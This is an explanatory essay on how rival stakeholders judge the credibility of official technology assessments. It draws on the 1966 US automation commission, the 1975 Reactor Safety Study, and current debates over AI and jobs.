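# What makes an official technology assessment credible to rival stakeholders

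## What an assessment is, and how rivals judge one

A technology assessment is a study that informs public decisions by setting out what a technology can do and what its effects may be. Since the 1960s, governments, scientific academies, laboratories and international panels have published such studies on subjects including factory automation, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and artificial intelligence. A risk assessment is narrower, estimating only how likely a particular harm is and how large it would be.

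A city deciding whether to replace its diesel buses with battery-electric ones could use both a technology assessment and a risk assessment. The technology assessment would cover how far the buses run on a cold day, what the depots and the local grid would need, and how the mechanics' work would change. The risk assessment would take one danger, such as a battery fire in a depot, and estimate how often it would occur and how many people each fire would injure.

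In *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, the policy scholars Clark, Mitchell and Cash define assessments in general as "formal efforts to assemble selected knowledge" and make it public in a form useful for decisions. "Formal" means that an outsider can tell who took part, what they produced and which body issued it. "Selected" means that somebody chose what went in. A private memo to a minister does not count. For Clark and colleagues, decision makers include companies and campaign groups as well as officials.

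Most official assessments come from a few kinds of organization. Analysts at state planning bureaus work out the consequences of policies that ministers are considering. National academies, societies of elected scientists, convene expert committees; in the United States the National Research Council does this work. Public and corporate laboratories assess technologies, often ones they also develop. International panels bring together scientists from many countries. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, founded in 1902, does this for fish stocks.

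Any assessment of a contested technology has to serve rival stakeholders, meaning parties with opposed interests in the outcome. Some assessments are used by companies, trade unions, campaigners and governments alike. Others are rejected by one side on the day of publication, or by everyone. The quality of the science explains part of the difference, but less than scientists tend to assume.

### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

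A research programme at Harvard University around 2000 produced a widely used account of what audiences look for in an assessment. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) separates three qualities. Salience, or relevance, means that the information bears on a choice the audience faces. A farmer, for example, needs to know when the rains will come as well as how much will fall. Credibility means that the information meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Legitimacy means that the process was unbiased and fair, and took account of the values and circumstances of the people it affects.

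All three are judgements, and audiences with different interests judge differently. State officials in the American Great Plains may trust a geological survey's study of an aquifer because good geologists wrote it and peers reviewed it, while landowners above the aquifer dismiss it because they think the geologists do not know local conditions. Few readers on either side can check the hydrology. As Cash and colleagues put it, they judge credibility by proxy, using the scientific procedure, the people who took part and the past record of the organisations involved.

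An assessment can fail on any one quality, even when the complaint isn't about bad science. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s addressed questions that held little interest for its main audience, the governments party to the biodiversity treaty, and they largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that too few of their own scientists were taking part.

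The cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador is a harder case because the unfairness and the error had the same cause. Before the stocks collapsed, government scientists estimated their size with catch data from the large offshore boats. They had no comparable way to include the decline that inshore fishermen were seeing, so the estimates left out a warning. The inshore fishermen doubted the numbers, but Cash and colleagues read their main grievance as one of legitimacy, because the process counted only the other side's observations. Canada's fisheries department later opened the assessments to more participants, and preliminary interviews suggested that both trust in the numbers and the sense of fairness improved.

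Cash and colleagues conclude from such cases that each quality has a threshold. An assessment that falls below any of these thresholds for a given audience will probably not influence that audience, however well it does on the other two qualities. Meeting all three does not guarantee influence. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a later paper from the same line of research, recommends raising all three qualities at once.

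A measure that raises one quality can lower another. Plant breeders at an international maize and wheat centre once kept farmers out of their trials to standardise the experiments. The science stayed respectable, but the crops lacked the taste and storage life farmers wanted. Involving stakeholders carries the opposite risk, since readers may suspect that stakeholder interests shaped the findings.

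Suppose the city with the electric buses appoints six university scientists to assess the fire risk for a fleet of 200. They find reports of 30 fires worldwide in 60,000 bus-years, a bus-year being one bus in service for one year. That is one fire in 2,000 bus-years, so they forecast one in the city's fleet every ten years. The city then adds two engineers from the bus maker, who know from company records that 24 of the 30 fires broke out in an older battery design. That design accounted for 20,000 of the bus-years and is no longer on sale. Without it, there were six fires in 40,000 bus-years, and the forecast for the city falls to one fire every 33 years.

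If the records are right, the lower estimate is much better, and the university scientists could not have reached it alone. The mayor finds the assessment more credible than before. The drivers' union notices that two people whose employer wants the contract have cut the risk estimate by 70 per cent, using records that nobody else has seen. The union now finds the process less fair and, because it cannot check the records, the estimate less believable. The city could let an engineer chosen by the union inspect the files, but if the inspection takes four months and the council votes in three, the report will come too late to affect the vote.

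### How firm the framework is

The evidence for this comes from comparative case studies. Cash and colleagues drew on four fields (aquifers, El Niño forecasts, crop breeding and fisheries), on workshops with practitioners and on earlier literature. Clark and colleagues write that they set out to explore propositions rather than to test hypotheses. They had expected a report's content, and the links between its producers and users, to explain most of the differences in influence. Halfway through, they concluded that the report was the wrong thing to study and that the long process of asking, arguing and checking around it mattered more. This finding is real but imprecise, and nobody in the programme claims to know where the thresholds lie or to have a formula for balancing one quality against another.

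Heink and colleagues (2015) examined the three qualities as criteria for judging bodies that link science and policy, and found them hard to define and measure. The qualities also overlap. Cash and colleagues treat the people and organisations that take part as a proxy for credibility, and the choice of participants as a ground for legitimacy, so a single fact about a panel's membership counts towards two of the three scores. In *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security*, a respected regional host institution counts towards legitimacy, but on the 2002 definitions it could as easily count towards credibility. Explanations based on these qualities also risk being circular, because an analyst who already knows that an assessment failed can nearly always find a quality that it lacked.

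The best reply to the charge of circularity is that salience, credibility and legitimacy are judgements people make, so researchers can ask about them before the outcome is known. This answers the charge, at least for studies that do this, but it does not provide a scale. *From regional climate models to usable information* gives the condition as being salient enough, credible enough and legitimate enough, and the difficulty is deciding how much is enough. The framework is therefore better at listing the ways an assessment can fail than at predicting which one will succeed. What rivals do afterwards is better evidence of whether an assessment succeeded than a score.

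### Acceptance, truth and influence

Rivals accept an assessment when they use its findings as common ground, even while they disagree about what to do. Outsiders can see this when opposed parties cite the same finding in their own documents, stop commissioning counter-studies, and bargain from the finding, as a union and an employer do when they start from one inflation forecast and argue only about the pay rise.

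Each sign can mislead by itself. *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz 2004) recounts a dispute over an experiment that would have tracked ocean warming by timing sound waves. Biologists and environmentalists feared it would harm whales, and a National Research Council committee could neither confirm nor rule out the harm. The oceanographers took the committee's report as permission to go ahead, while the biologists took it as support for their opposition. Both sides cited the report without agreeing on any finding. Similarly, a party may stop paying for rival studies because it has run out of money. The signs are most convincing together, especially when they come from a party that the finding hurt.

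An assessment can also be accepted and still be wrong. In 1985 seismologists at the US Geological Survey gave a 95 per cent probability that a mid-size earthquake would strike the Parkfield stretch of the San Andreas fault by 1993. State and national expert bodies endorsed the forecast. No such earthquake came until 2004, and later analysts found that the forecasters had underused the available data and understood the fault poorly. Sarewitz points out that Parkfield lies in thinly populated farmland, so a wrong forecast would do little harm and few people had a motive to attack it. Had the forecast concerned San Francisco, he argues, critics from every side would have challenged it and the stated certainty would have dropped. Acceptance is therefore better evidence of sound science when it has survived hostile scrutiny than when nobody had reason to object.

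Acceptance is also different from influence on policy. For more than a decade, scientists working for the US Department of Energy estimated that between 0.1 and 1 millimetre of water a year seeped through the rock at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the department wanted to bury nuclear waste. That rate was low enough to meet the safety standard. Outside review bodies pressed the department to dig a tunnel and sample the rock directly, and the samples contained isotopes from atmospheric bomb tests, a sign that some water had travelled 300 metres down in under 50 years. Seven outside experts then put the likely range at 1 to 30 millimetres a year, though attempts to repeat the isotope analysis gave inconsistent results. The dispute was still unresolved in July 2002, but policy moved because one party controlled the decision, and President George W. Bush signed the resolution that let the department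 apply for a construction licence.

Conversely, rivals can agree on the facts for years before any law changes. Clark and colleagues at first measured influence by changes in what governments did. This missed much of what assessments had done, so they also counted changes in beliefs, in goals and in who takes part in a debate.

### When the quarrel is about values

Sarewitz has a more basic objection to the whole enterprise. He grants that scientists produce reliable facts, but argues that nature is complex enough to yield far more of them than anyone can add up, so each side in a dispute can assemble a sound collection that fits its values. He calls this an "excess of objectivity". More research gives every side more facts to choose from. It also brings in more disciplines, which tend to see the same thing differently. An oceanographer and a marine biologist may worry about different things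 in the same acoustic experiment without either being corrupt. On this view, scientific uncertainty in a heated dispute is largely a lack of fit among competing bodies of knowledge, and it can grow as research proceeds, as it did at Yucca Mountain.

Sarewitz's contrasting case is the American presidential election of 2000, which was decided by 537 votes out of almost six million in Florida. More than 175,000 ballots had gone uncounted because they seemed to show two choices or none. A recount sponsored by a newspaper later found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rule for a valid ballot. Sarewitz imagines giving the count to statisticians, engineers and psychologists who dispute each other's methods, and doubts that they would ever have produced a number that both parties accepted as correct. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and he argues that the public broadly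 accepted the result because it accepted the rules.

The comparison supports the claim that people can accept the result of a fair procedure without agreeing on the facts. It is less useful as a model for assessors, because an expert panel, unlike a supreme court, cannot end a dispute by ruling on it. Sarewitz proposes debating the values in politics first and setting scientific priorities afterwards. He also suggests a "quiet period" in gridlocked controversies, during which anyone who made a scientific claim in public debate would have to declare the values and private interests behind it.

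Assessment can still be useful even if much of this is true. Acceptance, in the sense used here, requires rivals to share some findings but not values. Values can also enter early, through the choice of question. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and water managers decided what they wanted from a model of their aquifer before the hydrologists built it. They wanted to know, for instance, what would happen to the water table under a cap on pumping, or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Cash and colleagues report that both farmers and officials found the results usable. Sarewitz names the agreement to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals as the most likely counter-example to his thesis, though he credits a receptive diplomatic climate and the arrival of substitutes as much as the science. His argument is much weaker where the parties share a practical question than where they want different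 things from the technology and no finding would change what any of them asks for.

### Who counts as an expert

If people judge credibility by proxy, it matters whether they see the same proxies. *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2010) tested this on about 1,500 American adults. The study placed each person on two scales of values, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. Participants saw a photograph and short career summary of a fictional author, who had a doctorate from one leading university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. They were also randomly assigned an excerpt from the author's book that presented a risk either as well established or as slight and uncertain. The topics were climate change, nuclear waste disposal and laws that let people carry concealed handguns.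 Participants then said whether they agreed that the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

Whether people accepted the same author as an expert depended on their values and the position he took, though his credentials never changed. When he called climate change an established danger, egalitarian communitarians were more likely than hierarchical individualists to call him an expert, by more than 60 percentage points. When he called the evidence unsettled, hierarchical individualists were much more likely to call him one. The same pattern held for nuclear waste and handguns.

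Druckman and McGrath (2019) offered another explanation for this result. They argued that findings of this kind do not show people bending evidence to protect their values. Someone who already believes, for whatever reason, that the climate is in danger may sensibly give less credence to a stranger who denies it, just as a reader would to an astronomer who said the sun orbits the earth. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, choosing eminent panel members will not by itself persuade people who expected the opposite finding.

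Presentation can narrow the gap somewhat. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, reports an experiment with about 3,000 people in the United States and England that extended the earlier work but did not repeat it. Participants who read about geoengineering (large technical interventions in the climate) before judging a climate study were less divided by their values over whether the study was sound. Both experiments tested members of the public who read a short text alone. Neither measured the effect on organised rivals, which may be smaller because a trade association or a union has staff who can read the annexes and a reputation to lose by misreporting them.

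### Six questions for every case

Audiences judge the process as well as the findings, so the useful facts about an assessment are mostly facts about who did what.

Rivals judge an assessment by who commissioned it, who wrote it and who could check its data. At Yucca Mountain, the agency that sponsored the research also had to get the site built. One analyst whom Sarewitz quotes thought the scientists had little organisational reason to ask whether the low figure was wrong, but saw no fraud. Rivals can see from a list of authors whose experience went into an assessment, and the inshore cod fishermen could see that theirs had not. The bus engineers' records would have persuaded more people if the union had been able to open them.

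Rivals can check who approved the summary and how the assessors recorded dissent. Most readers see only the summary, and the people who approve it may not have done the work. Governments, for example, approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. When members disagree, a panel can print a minority view, widen a range or leave the disagreement out. Sarewitz sat on a National Research Council panel on climate feedbacks whose draft warned that further research might not soon reduce uncertainty. By his account, reviewers objected, and the panel learned that the report would not be published unless the warning was removed. The warning was removed, as was the word "uncertainty" in the title.

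Rivals can differ over whether they accept an assessment's result, and their positions can change. An assessment gains or loses credibility as people find out whether the scientists were right, so a party's acceptance in the month of publication may be a poor guide to its position ten years later.

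## Automation and jobs: the US commission of 1964 to 1966

In December 1964 President Lyndon Johnson appointed the members of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which Congress had created that summer to study how new machines were affecting American jobs. Unemployment had stood near 3 per cent at the end of the Korean war. It then rose and fell with the business cycle, but each recovery stalled at a higher rate than the one before, and many people blamed the computer-directed machines that had begun to run assembly lines and do clerical work. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes an "automation panic" in the press and among the public. Interest groups wanted the government to act but disagreed sharply about what it should do.

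The dispute was partly about the causes of unemployment. The president's Council of Economic Advisers held that faster growth would create work for people displaced by machines. *Automation and the State*, an article in the magazine Commentary, replied that output had recently grown by as much as 6 per cent in a year without creating jobs for the displaced, the young or the unskilled. The council's view called for tax cuts or more public spending, which would do little for these groups if the article was right.

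A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the proposed commission in July 1964. The published record, *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), includes letters from the president of the Machinists' union and the chairman of United Aircraft, so unions and employers both wrote to Congress about the commission before it existed. The law that created the commission gave it one year and required it to look ten years ahead.

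### Who sat on it

Fourteen people signed the commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). Walter Reuther led the United Automobile Workers and Joseph Beirne the Communications Workers. Albert Hayes, who had written to the Senate as president of the Machinists, had since left that post. Four members came from business: Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, Edwin Land of Polaroid, Philip Sporn of American Electric Power and Thomas Watson, the chairman of IBM. Whitney Young directed the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation. The chairman, Howard Bowen, was an economist who ran the University of Iowa, and Robert Solow of MIT was the only other economist. The remaining members were the sociologist Daniel Bell, the labour lawyer Benjamin Aaron, Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, who ran her own firm, and Robert Ryan, who headed a regional development corporation in Pittsburgh.

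Watson had the most obvious conflict of interest, since IBM made and sold computers. He joined in July 1965 after another member died. He took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation that involved computers, and the commission told its readers that he had.

The administration also had a stake in the findings. It had cut taxes in early 1964 to raise demand, and a finding that weak demand had caused the unemployment would support that decision. The secretaries of labor and commerce chaired a committee of officials that advised the commission, and the Department of Labor lent it offices. But outsiders could check most of the evidence. The main figures on productivity and employment came from public statistics. Outside experts wrote background studies, which the commission published without endorsing any of them. The studies ran to 1,787 pages, according to a critical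 reviewer in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. A union or trade association that doubted the conclusions could have its own economists analyze the same numbers.

### From a quarrel to a sum

Congress had asked about the pace of technological change. Because nobody can measure that directly, the commission used output per man-hour, the goods and services that an hour of work produces, reasoning that any upheaval large enough to disrupt the whole economy would show up there. In the private economy, output per man-hour grew by 2 per cent a year over the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1965. Much of the acceleration came from farming. Outside farming, the growth rate rose only from 2 to 2.5 per cent. Output per man-hour doubles in about 36 years at 2 per cent growth and in about 24 years at 3 per cent. The commissioners thought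 this fast enough to explain why people felt that everything was changing, but they did not think it showed a sharp break with the past or an economy about to run out of work.

The commissioners also wanted to know how long an invention takes to affect the economy. Frank Lynn, who studied 20 major innovations for them, found that the average gap between a basic discovery and the start of commercial development had shrunk from 30 years in the early twentieth century to 9 years after 1945, with about 5 more years before the product reached the market. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries and found only a slight and unclear tendency for new methods to spread faster than before. The commissioners admitted that so few cases could not be conclusive, but they still inferred that most of the major discoveries that would have a significant economic effect within ten years were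 already in commercial development, where people could readily identify them.

The commission then connected productivity to unemployment. If each worker produces 3 per cent more this year and customers buy no more than last year, employers need about 3 per cent fewer workers. New people also come looking for jobs. Unemployment therefore holds steady only if output grows as fast as productivity and the labour force combined, minus any fall in average working hours. For the years ahead, the commission expected productivity across the economy, including government, to rise by about 2.8 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.9 per cent. Hours had been falling by 0.3 or 0.4 per cent a year. So output would have to grow by more than 4 per cent a year to keep unemployment steady, and the American economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5 per cent for long.

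The same calculation fitted the recent past. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by 2.4 per cent a year and unemployment rose. The commissioners calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have prevented the rise. After 1960 growth averaged slightly more than 4.5 per cent, and by the end of 1965 unemployment had fallen from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent. They concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". In their view, unemployment had been high because demand grew slowly, though technology had helped to determine who was out of work.

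For those people the losses could be severe. Since the war, farm productivity had risen by 5.7 per cent a year but farm output by only 1.4 per cent, and the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Coal mining lost 46 per cent of its jobs in seven years. The commission described the labour market as a queue, with the workers employers find most attractive at the front. Employers hire from the front and reach the back only when demand is strong. Workers with little schooling stood at the back, as did many black workers, because of poorer schooling and plain discrimination.

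The commissioners could use the queue to test the Commentary critic's claim. If machines had made the least educated workers unemployable, economic growth should not have reduced their unemployment. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent among workers with eight years of schooling or less, and from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent among college graduates. One good year is weak evidence, and the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Still, the test could have supported the critic's claim, and the result counted against it.

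The forecast is weaker than the account of the past. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 88.7 million jobs in 1975, about 18.3 million more than in 1964, with roughly as many jobs for unskilled labourers as before. The projection cannot show whether mass unemployment is coming, because the commission had the Bureau assume that the public and its officials would not allow demand to slow again. The commissioners added that any future rise in unemployment would be "the fault of public policy". Hardly any evidence could count against that claim, because every rise in unemployment can be attributed to a failure of policy.

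### What the members objected to

The covering letter described the report as the members' "general agreement" and acknowledged that individual members might not endorse every detail. Members who objected wrote signed comments, which the commission printed at the ends of chapters.

The union and business members did not dispute the figures on the pace of change, but they made opposite complaints about how the report treated it. Beirne, Hayes and Reuther, joined by Hoffman and Young, regretted the lack of a "tone of urgency" and pointed out that productivity growth had risen by more than half since before the war. Sporn, joined by Haggerty, thought the report gave too little credit to technology and called automation a logical extension of 200 years of progress.

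The commissioners differed much more over remedies. Sporn opposed a federal takeover of the state employment offices, which he feared would bring uniform mediocrity, and Haggerty broadly agreed with him. Hayes, Reuther and Young wanted the president to make federal contractors list their vacancies with the public employment service. If voluntary listing failed among other employers, they wanted a law denying a tax benefit to those who refused. The commission also proposed a standing body of private citizens to discuss national goals. Sporn saw in it "the denial of the essence of a free society", while the three union leaders, with Bell and Young, found it too timid and asked for national economic planning of the kind practised in Western Europe. The commission also recommended organising regional development through the districts of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, although both Sporn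 and the union leaders rejected the idea.

Johnson had asked the commission to consider the proper length of the working day, week, year and lifetime. After many hours of debate, the members reported that they could not agree on any meaningful recommendation and unanimously decided that nothing would be gained by documenting their differences. Readers can therefore learn Sporn's view of regional policy but not what he or Reuther proposed on overtime. The omission matters because working hours were part of the commission's own calculation. A shorter working week was both a possible answer to unemployment and a bargaining demand, so on this question the analysis could not be separated from the members' interests.

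The commission's proposals on public employment and income support caused less disagreement than one might expect. It recommended that government act as employer of last resort, starting with perhaps $2 billion for about 500,000 full-time jobs in places such as hospitals, schools and parks. It also wanted a floor under family incomes, and it asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the treasury pays families whose income falls below a set level. Cost estimates ran from $2 billion a year to more than $20 billion, depending on that level. No business member signed a comment against the jobs program or the income proposals. The comments on the income chapter came from the union leaders and their allies, who wanted firmer minimum standards for welfare payments in the meantime. Business members may have raised no objection partly because, on income support, the commission asked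 mainly for a study, and because Milton Friedman, a leading free-market economist, advocated the negative income tax.

### Did the shared diagnosis hold?

The commission's members accepted its diagnosis. None of them disputed the productivity figures or the account of demand in a signed comment, and they said they were unanimously convinced that adequate total income and employment mattered most for adjusting to technological change. Falling unemployment made agreement easier. The rate was 5.1 per cent when the law creating the commission passed and 4.0 per cent as the members finished writing, so the tax cut seemed to be confirming the diagnosis while they debated it. The union leaders might have been less patient during a recession. Even in 1966, their comment on planning called the "blind forces of the marketplace" inadequate, which suggests that they did not expect managing demand to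 be enough.

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books gave a less flattering explanation, that the members had been determined to agree no matter what and had done so by leaving out the questions that would divide them. For example, the commission did not address the risk that, if the government raised demand, unions and companies would respond by raising wages and prices, and the extra spending would produce inflation instead of jobs. The reviewer hinted that the reasons for this omission were easy to guess.

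The other missing question was how technology divides income between workers and owners of capital. The reviewer illustrated it with horses. The United States had about 20 million of them in 1910. Their numbers had been rising for as long as anyone had counted, and each generation ate better and worked fewer hours than the last. A commission on horses' jobs in 1907 would have projected the trend forward. Cars, trucks and tractors then destroyed most of those jobs while the economy kept growing, and no amount of deficit spending would have saved them. The reviewer observed that people, unlike horses, can vote, so their incomes depend increasingly on politics.

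The evidence on how slowly inventions spread is a fair reply to this for the ten years that Congress asked about, but it is of little help for thirty or fifty years. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) judged that the commission's line about jobs and work had proved true for the 1960s, and that economists now dispute whether it will stay true. It added that an economist writing today would probably give inequality at least as much attention as unemployment. The agreement of 1966 was genuine, but it covered a narrower subject than the public's fear did.

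### What became of the recommendations

When the report came out, unemployment was down to 3.8 per cent and officials were starting to worry about inflation. The report lost relevance within weeks because the problem it addressed appeared to be going away. Opponents attacked its proposed remedies. *Income Without Work*, published in July 1966 by the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, criticised guaranteed incomes and cited the commission as proof that the idea had spread beyond a few dreamers.

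Johnson had said in his economic report to Congress that the idea of a basic income deserved further study, and early in 1968 he appointed a second commission, on income maintenance. In November 1969 it proposed a universal negative income tax under federal control. According to the *Heineman Commission Proposal*, an account of that report, the administration had partly wanted to postpone action until after the 1968 election. Agreement on the cause of unemployment did not produce a majority for paying to relieve it, and the first commission's larger proposals, including the basic income and guaranteed full employment, were eventually shelved amid what an essay on the history site Bunk describes as economic shifts and political caution.

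### The same question about AI

The US National Academies returned to the question in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025). The committee included the labour economists David Autor of MIT and Lawrence Katz of Harvard, and the computer scientists Tom Mitchell and Eric Horvitz. Horvitz had also helped write the academies' 2017 report on automation and the workforce. The committee was much stronger in economics than Johnson's commission, but the academies choose members as individual experts, and nobody signs on behalf of a union or trade association. Reuther, by contrast, could not easily have disowned the commission's findings a year after signing them in 1966. American unions and employers also lack a shared forecaster like the planning bureau whose figures Dutch unions and employers use.

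The body that most resembles the old commission is the private Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, which began work in June 2026 under Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House. The conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Urban Institute host it. Its organisers say the commissioners come from business, labour, academia and government. City Colleges of Chicago, whose chancellor has a seat, listed the 20 commissioners in *AEI-Urban Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* (2026). At least nine of them come from colleges, foundations, charities and research institutes, so organised labour and employers are unlikely to have as much influence as they did in 1965, when they filled half the seats.

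The new commission's funding and format may also affect how rivals receive its work. Congress paid for the 1966 report, while the new commission invites money from companies, foundations and individuals, and critics will want to know which companies gave. It also plans policy "playbooks" for several possible futures instead of a single forecast. This is sensible when nobody knows how fast AI will advance, but it lets a union and an employer each pick the future that suits its case.

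Congress has created nothing comparable. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), the former corporate lawyer Zoë Baird argues for a bipartisan commission of public and private members, citing as precedents the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of September 2001. But she focuses on catastrophic risk, and jobs are at most a side issue.

A similar commission today would have a harder time with data than the 1960s commission did. In July 2026 two senators, one from each party, were pressing for more and better figures on AI and work, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Experts told the paper that AI may mainly change the tasks people do, without causing mass unemployment. Government surveys are poor at detecting such changes. The commissioners had already noticed in 1966 that a new machine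 can transform an occupation without changing its title, and that changes inside a firm may never appear in the statistics.

Private records can fill some of the gap, but they are harder to trust. A payroll processor such as ADP sees each month who is on its clients' payrolls and what they earn, so its figures are quick and detailed. However, its clients are not a random sample of employers, and outsiders need its permission to see individual records. AI companies know more about tasks than anyone, because they can count how many users ask a model to draft contracts or debug code. Those counts do not show whether anybody lost a job, and the company decides how to classify the conversations and which totals to publish. A union has the same reason to doubt them as the bus drivers had to doubt the manufacturer's battery records. An economist with a library could rework the figures of 1966, but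 reworking these requires the consent of a company with an interest in the answer.

Meanwhile, unions have been endorsing remedies without waiting for agreement on the problem. In September 2026 the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers backed a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that would make the technology industry pay for training and a stronger safety net, as did Erika McEntarfer, a former commissioner of labor statistics (Sen. Mark Kelly's office, *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026).

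Other bills avoid the need for a forecast by acting only after unemployment rises. CBS News, in *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026), reports a proposal by Senator Ron Wyden to double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. Representative Greg Casar's bill revives something close to the public employment plan of 1966. A tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, would pay for work in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Wyden's trigger needs only the jobless rate, which unions and employers already use. If a trigger depended on AI being the cause, someone would have to decide whether it was, and in 1966 the commission thought it "at best difficult" to separate technology from other causes of job loss.

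## Nuclear accidents: the Reactor Safety Study of 1975

Johnson's commission had decades of public unemployment figures to argue from, but American officials had no such record for nuclear accidents, because no commercial reactor's core had yet melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) instead tried to calculate the risk by estimating how often enough equipment would fail at once to melt a core, and how many people would die as a result. About 60 people worked on it for three years under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), at a cost of about $3 million. Engineers still use its method, but the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary a little over three years after publishing it.

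### Why the government wanted a number

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957, while preparing a law on who would pay for a reactor accident, Congress asked how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that if a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water, and the emergency cooling and containment building also failed, the accident could kill 3,400 people and destroy $7 billion of property. The AEC polled experts and put the odds at about one in a million per reactor per year, but conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. Opponents of nuclear power could now cite an official death toll, and the AEC could answer only with expert guesses about the odds.

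*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that Congress asked for an update in 1964. Wellock is the official historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work, but his account is not flattering. Brookhaven's new figures were worse because newer reactors were larger and held more radioactive material, and the worst case reached perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC hired a firm to estimate the probability of such an accident. With few years of reactor operation as evidence, the firm could say only that a reactor should have a major accident at most once every 500 years, which would allow two a year among 1,000 reactors. A second method gave a probability so small that, even at its most pessimistic, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC's regulatory staff thought both estimates useless,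 and the agency published none of the update.

In 1966 experts reviewing two large reactors realised that a molten core might break through the containment building, which the AEC had relied on to keep radioactivity in, whatever happened inside. The AEC now had to argue that a meltdown was too unlikely to worry about, and it had no good way of showing this.

Several parties pressed the AEC for an answer. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for the unpublished update. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted the AEC to justify leaving the worst accidents out of its environmental statements. A lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue for the update, and the AEC decided it had to release the document. Its general manager hoped that a new study would overshadow the one from 1957. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who interviewed Rasmussen for the job in March 1972, wondered, "Do we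 dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

James Ramey, perhaps the most influential of the AEC's commissioners, did not want Rasmussen to estimate deaths until he had shown convincingly that the odds were low. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said. But Ramey saw the study's publicity value and added a section comparing nuclear risks with those people accept every day from cars, aeroplanes and lifts. By Wellock's account, this section became the executive summary. Ramey gave way on deaths in May 1973, after Rasmussen roughly estimated that a core melt with serious health effects was a one-in-a-million event. Rasmussen had not yet done much of the analysis. That September he told Congress that he expected the report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

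### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with one mishap, such as a leaking pipe, and traces what could happen next. At each branch a safety system either works or fails, and some paths end in a melted core. A fault tree starts with a failure and traces back everything that could have caused it. Engineers at Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for the American missile programme. Rasmussen's team combined the two methods, using event trees to list the paths to an accident and fault trees to estimate the odds at each branch. The technique has since spread far beyond reactors, and some researchers now apply it to AI models.

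In a hypothetical plant, a small pipe leaks once in every 100 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor running for one year. Emergency cooling should then start. If it does not, the operators can connect a backup water line, but they fail to do so one time in ten. The core melts only if both the cooling and the operators fail.

Suppose nobody has statistics on the emergency cooling as a whole, so the analyst draws a fault tree for it. The system fails if both of its pumps fail or if a valve they share sticks. Each pump fails one time in 100. The tree joins the pumps with an "and", so the analyst multiplies their probabilities and gets one in 10,000. The valve sticks one time in 10,000. The tree joins the valve to the pair of pumps with an "or", so the analyst adds the two probabilities and gets two in 10,000 for the whole system. Multiplying one leak in 100 reactor-years by two in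 10,000 and then by one in ten gives one core melt in 5 million reactor-years. The analyst then does the same for every other way an accident could begin and adds up the results.

Multiplying the probabilities makes the answer so small, but this is valid only if the two pumps fail independently. Suppose that one pump failure in ten has a cause that also stops the other pump, such as a technician setting both wrongly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Both pumps then fail together about 11 times in 10,000 instead of once, and the estimate rises to one melt in 850,000 reactor-years. Sparse data can cause errors just as large. If the valve has worked in all of 1,000 tests, its true failure rate may be one in 10,000, but it could also be two in 1,000, which would make the first estimate ten times as high.

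An earlier industry estimate had already shown how misleading it could be to assume that failures are independent. Around 1969 General Electric claimed that the odds of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance were less than one in 400 trillion. Hanauer called this "nonsense". A single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany, and American, Canadian and British experts put the odds between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

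Rasmussen's team tried to allow for common causes of failure. The most disputed example concerned three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction. One rod fails about one time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together one time in a trillion. If one rod failure in 100 also involves the other two, all three fail one time in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, a risk 500 times higher. The team had no firm reason to prefer either average.

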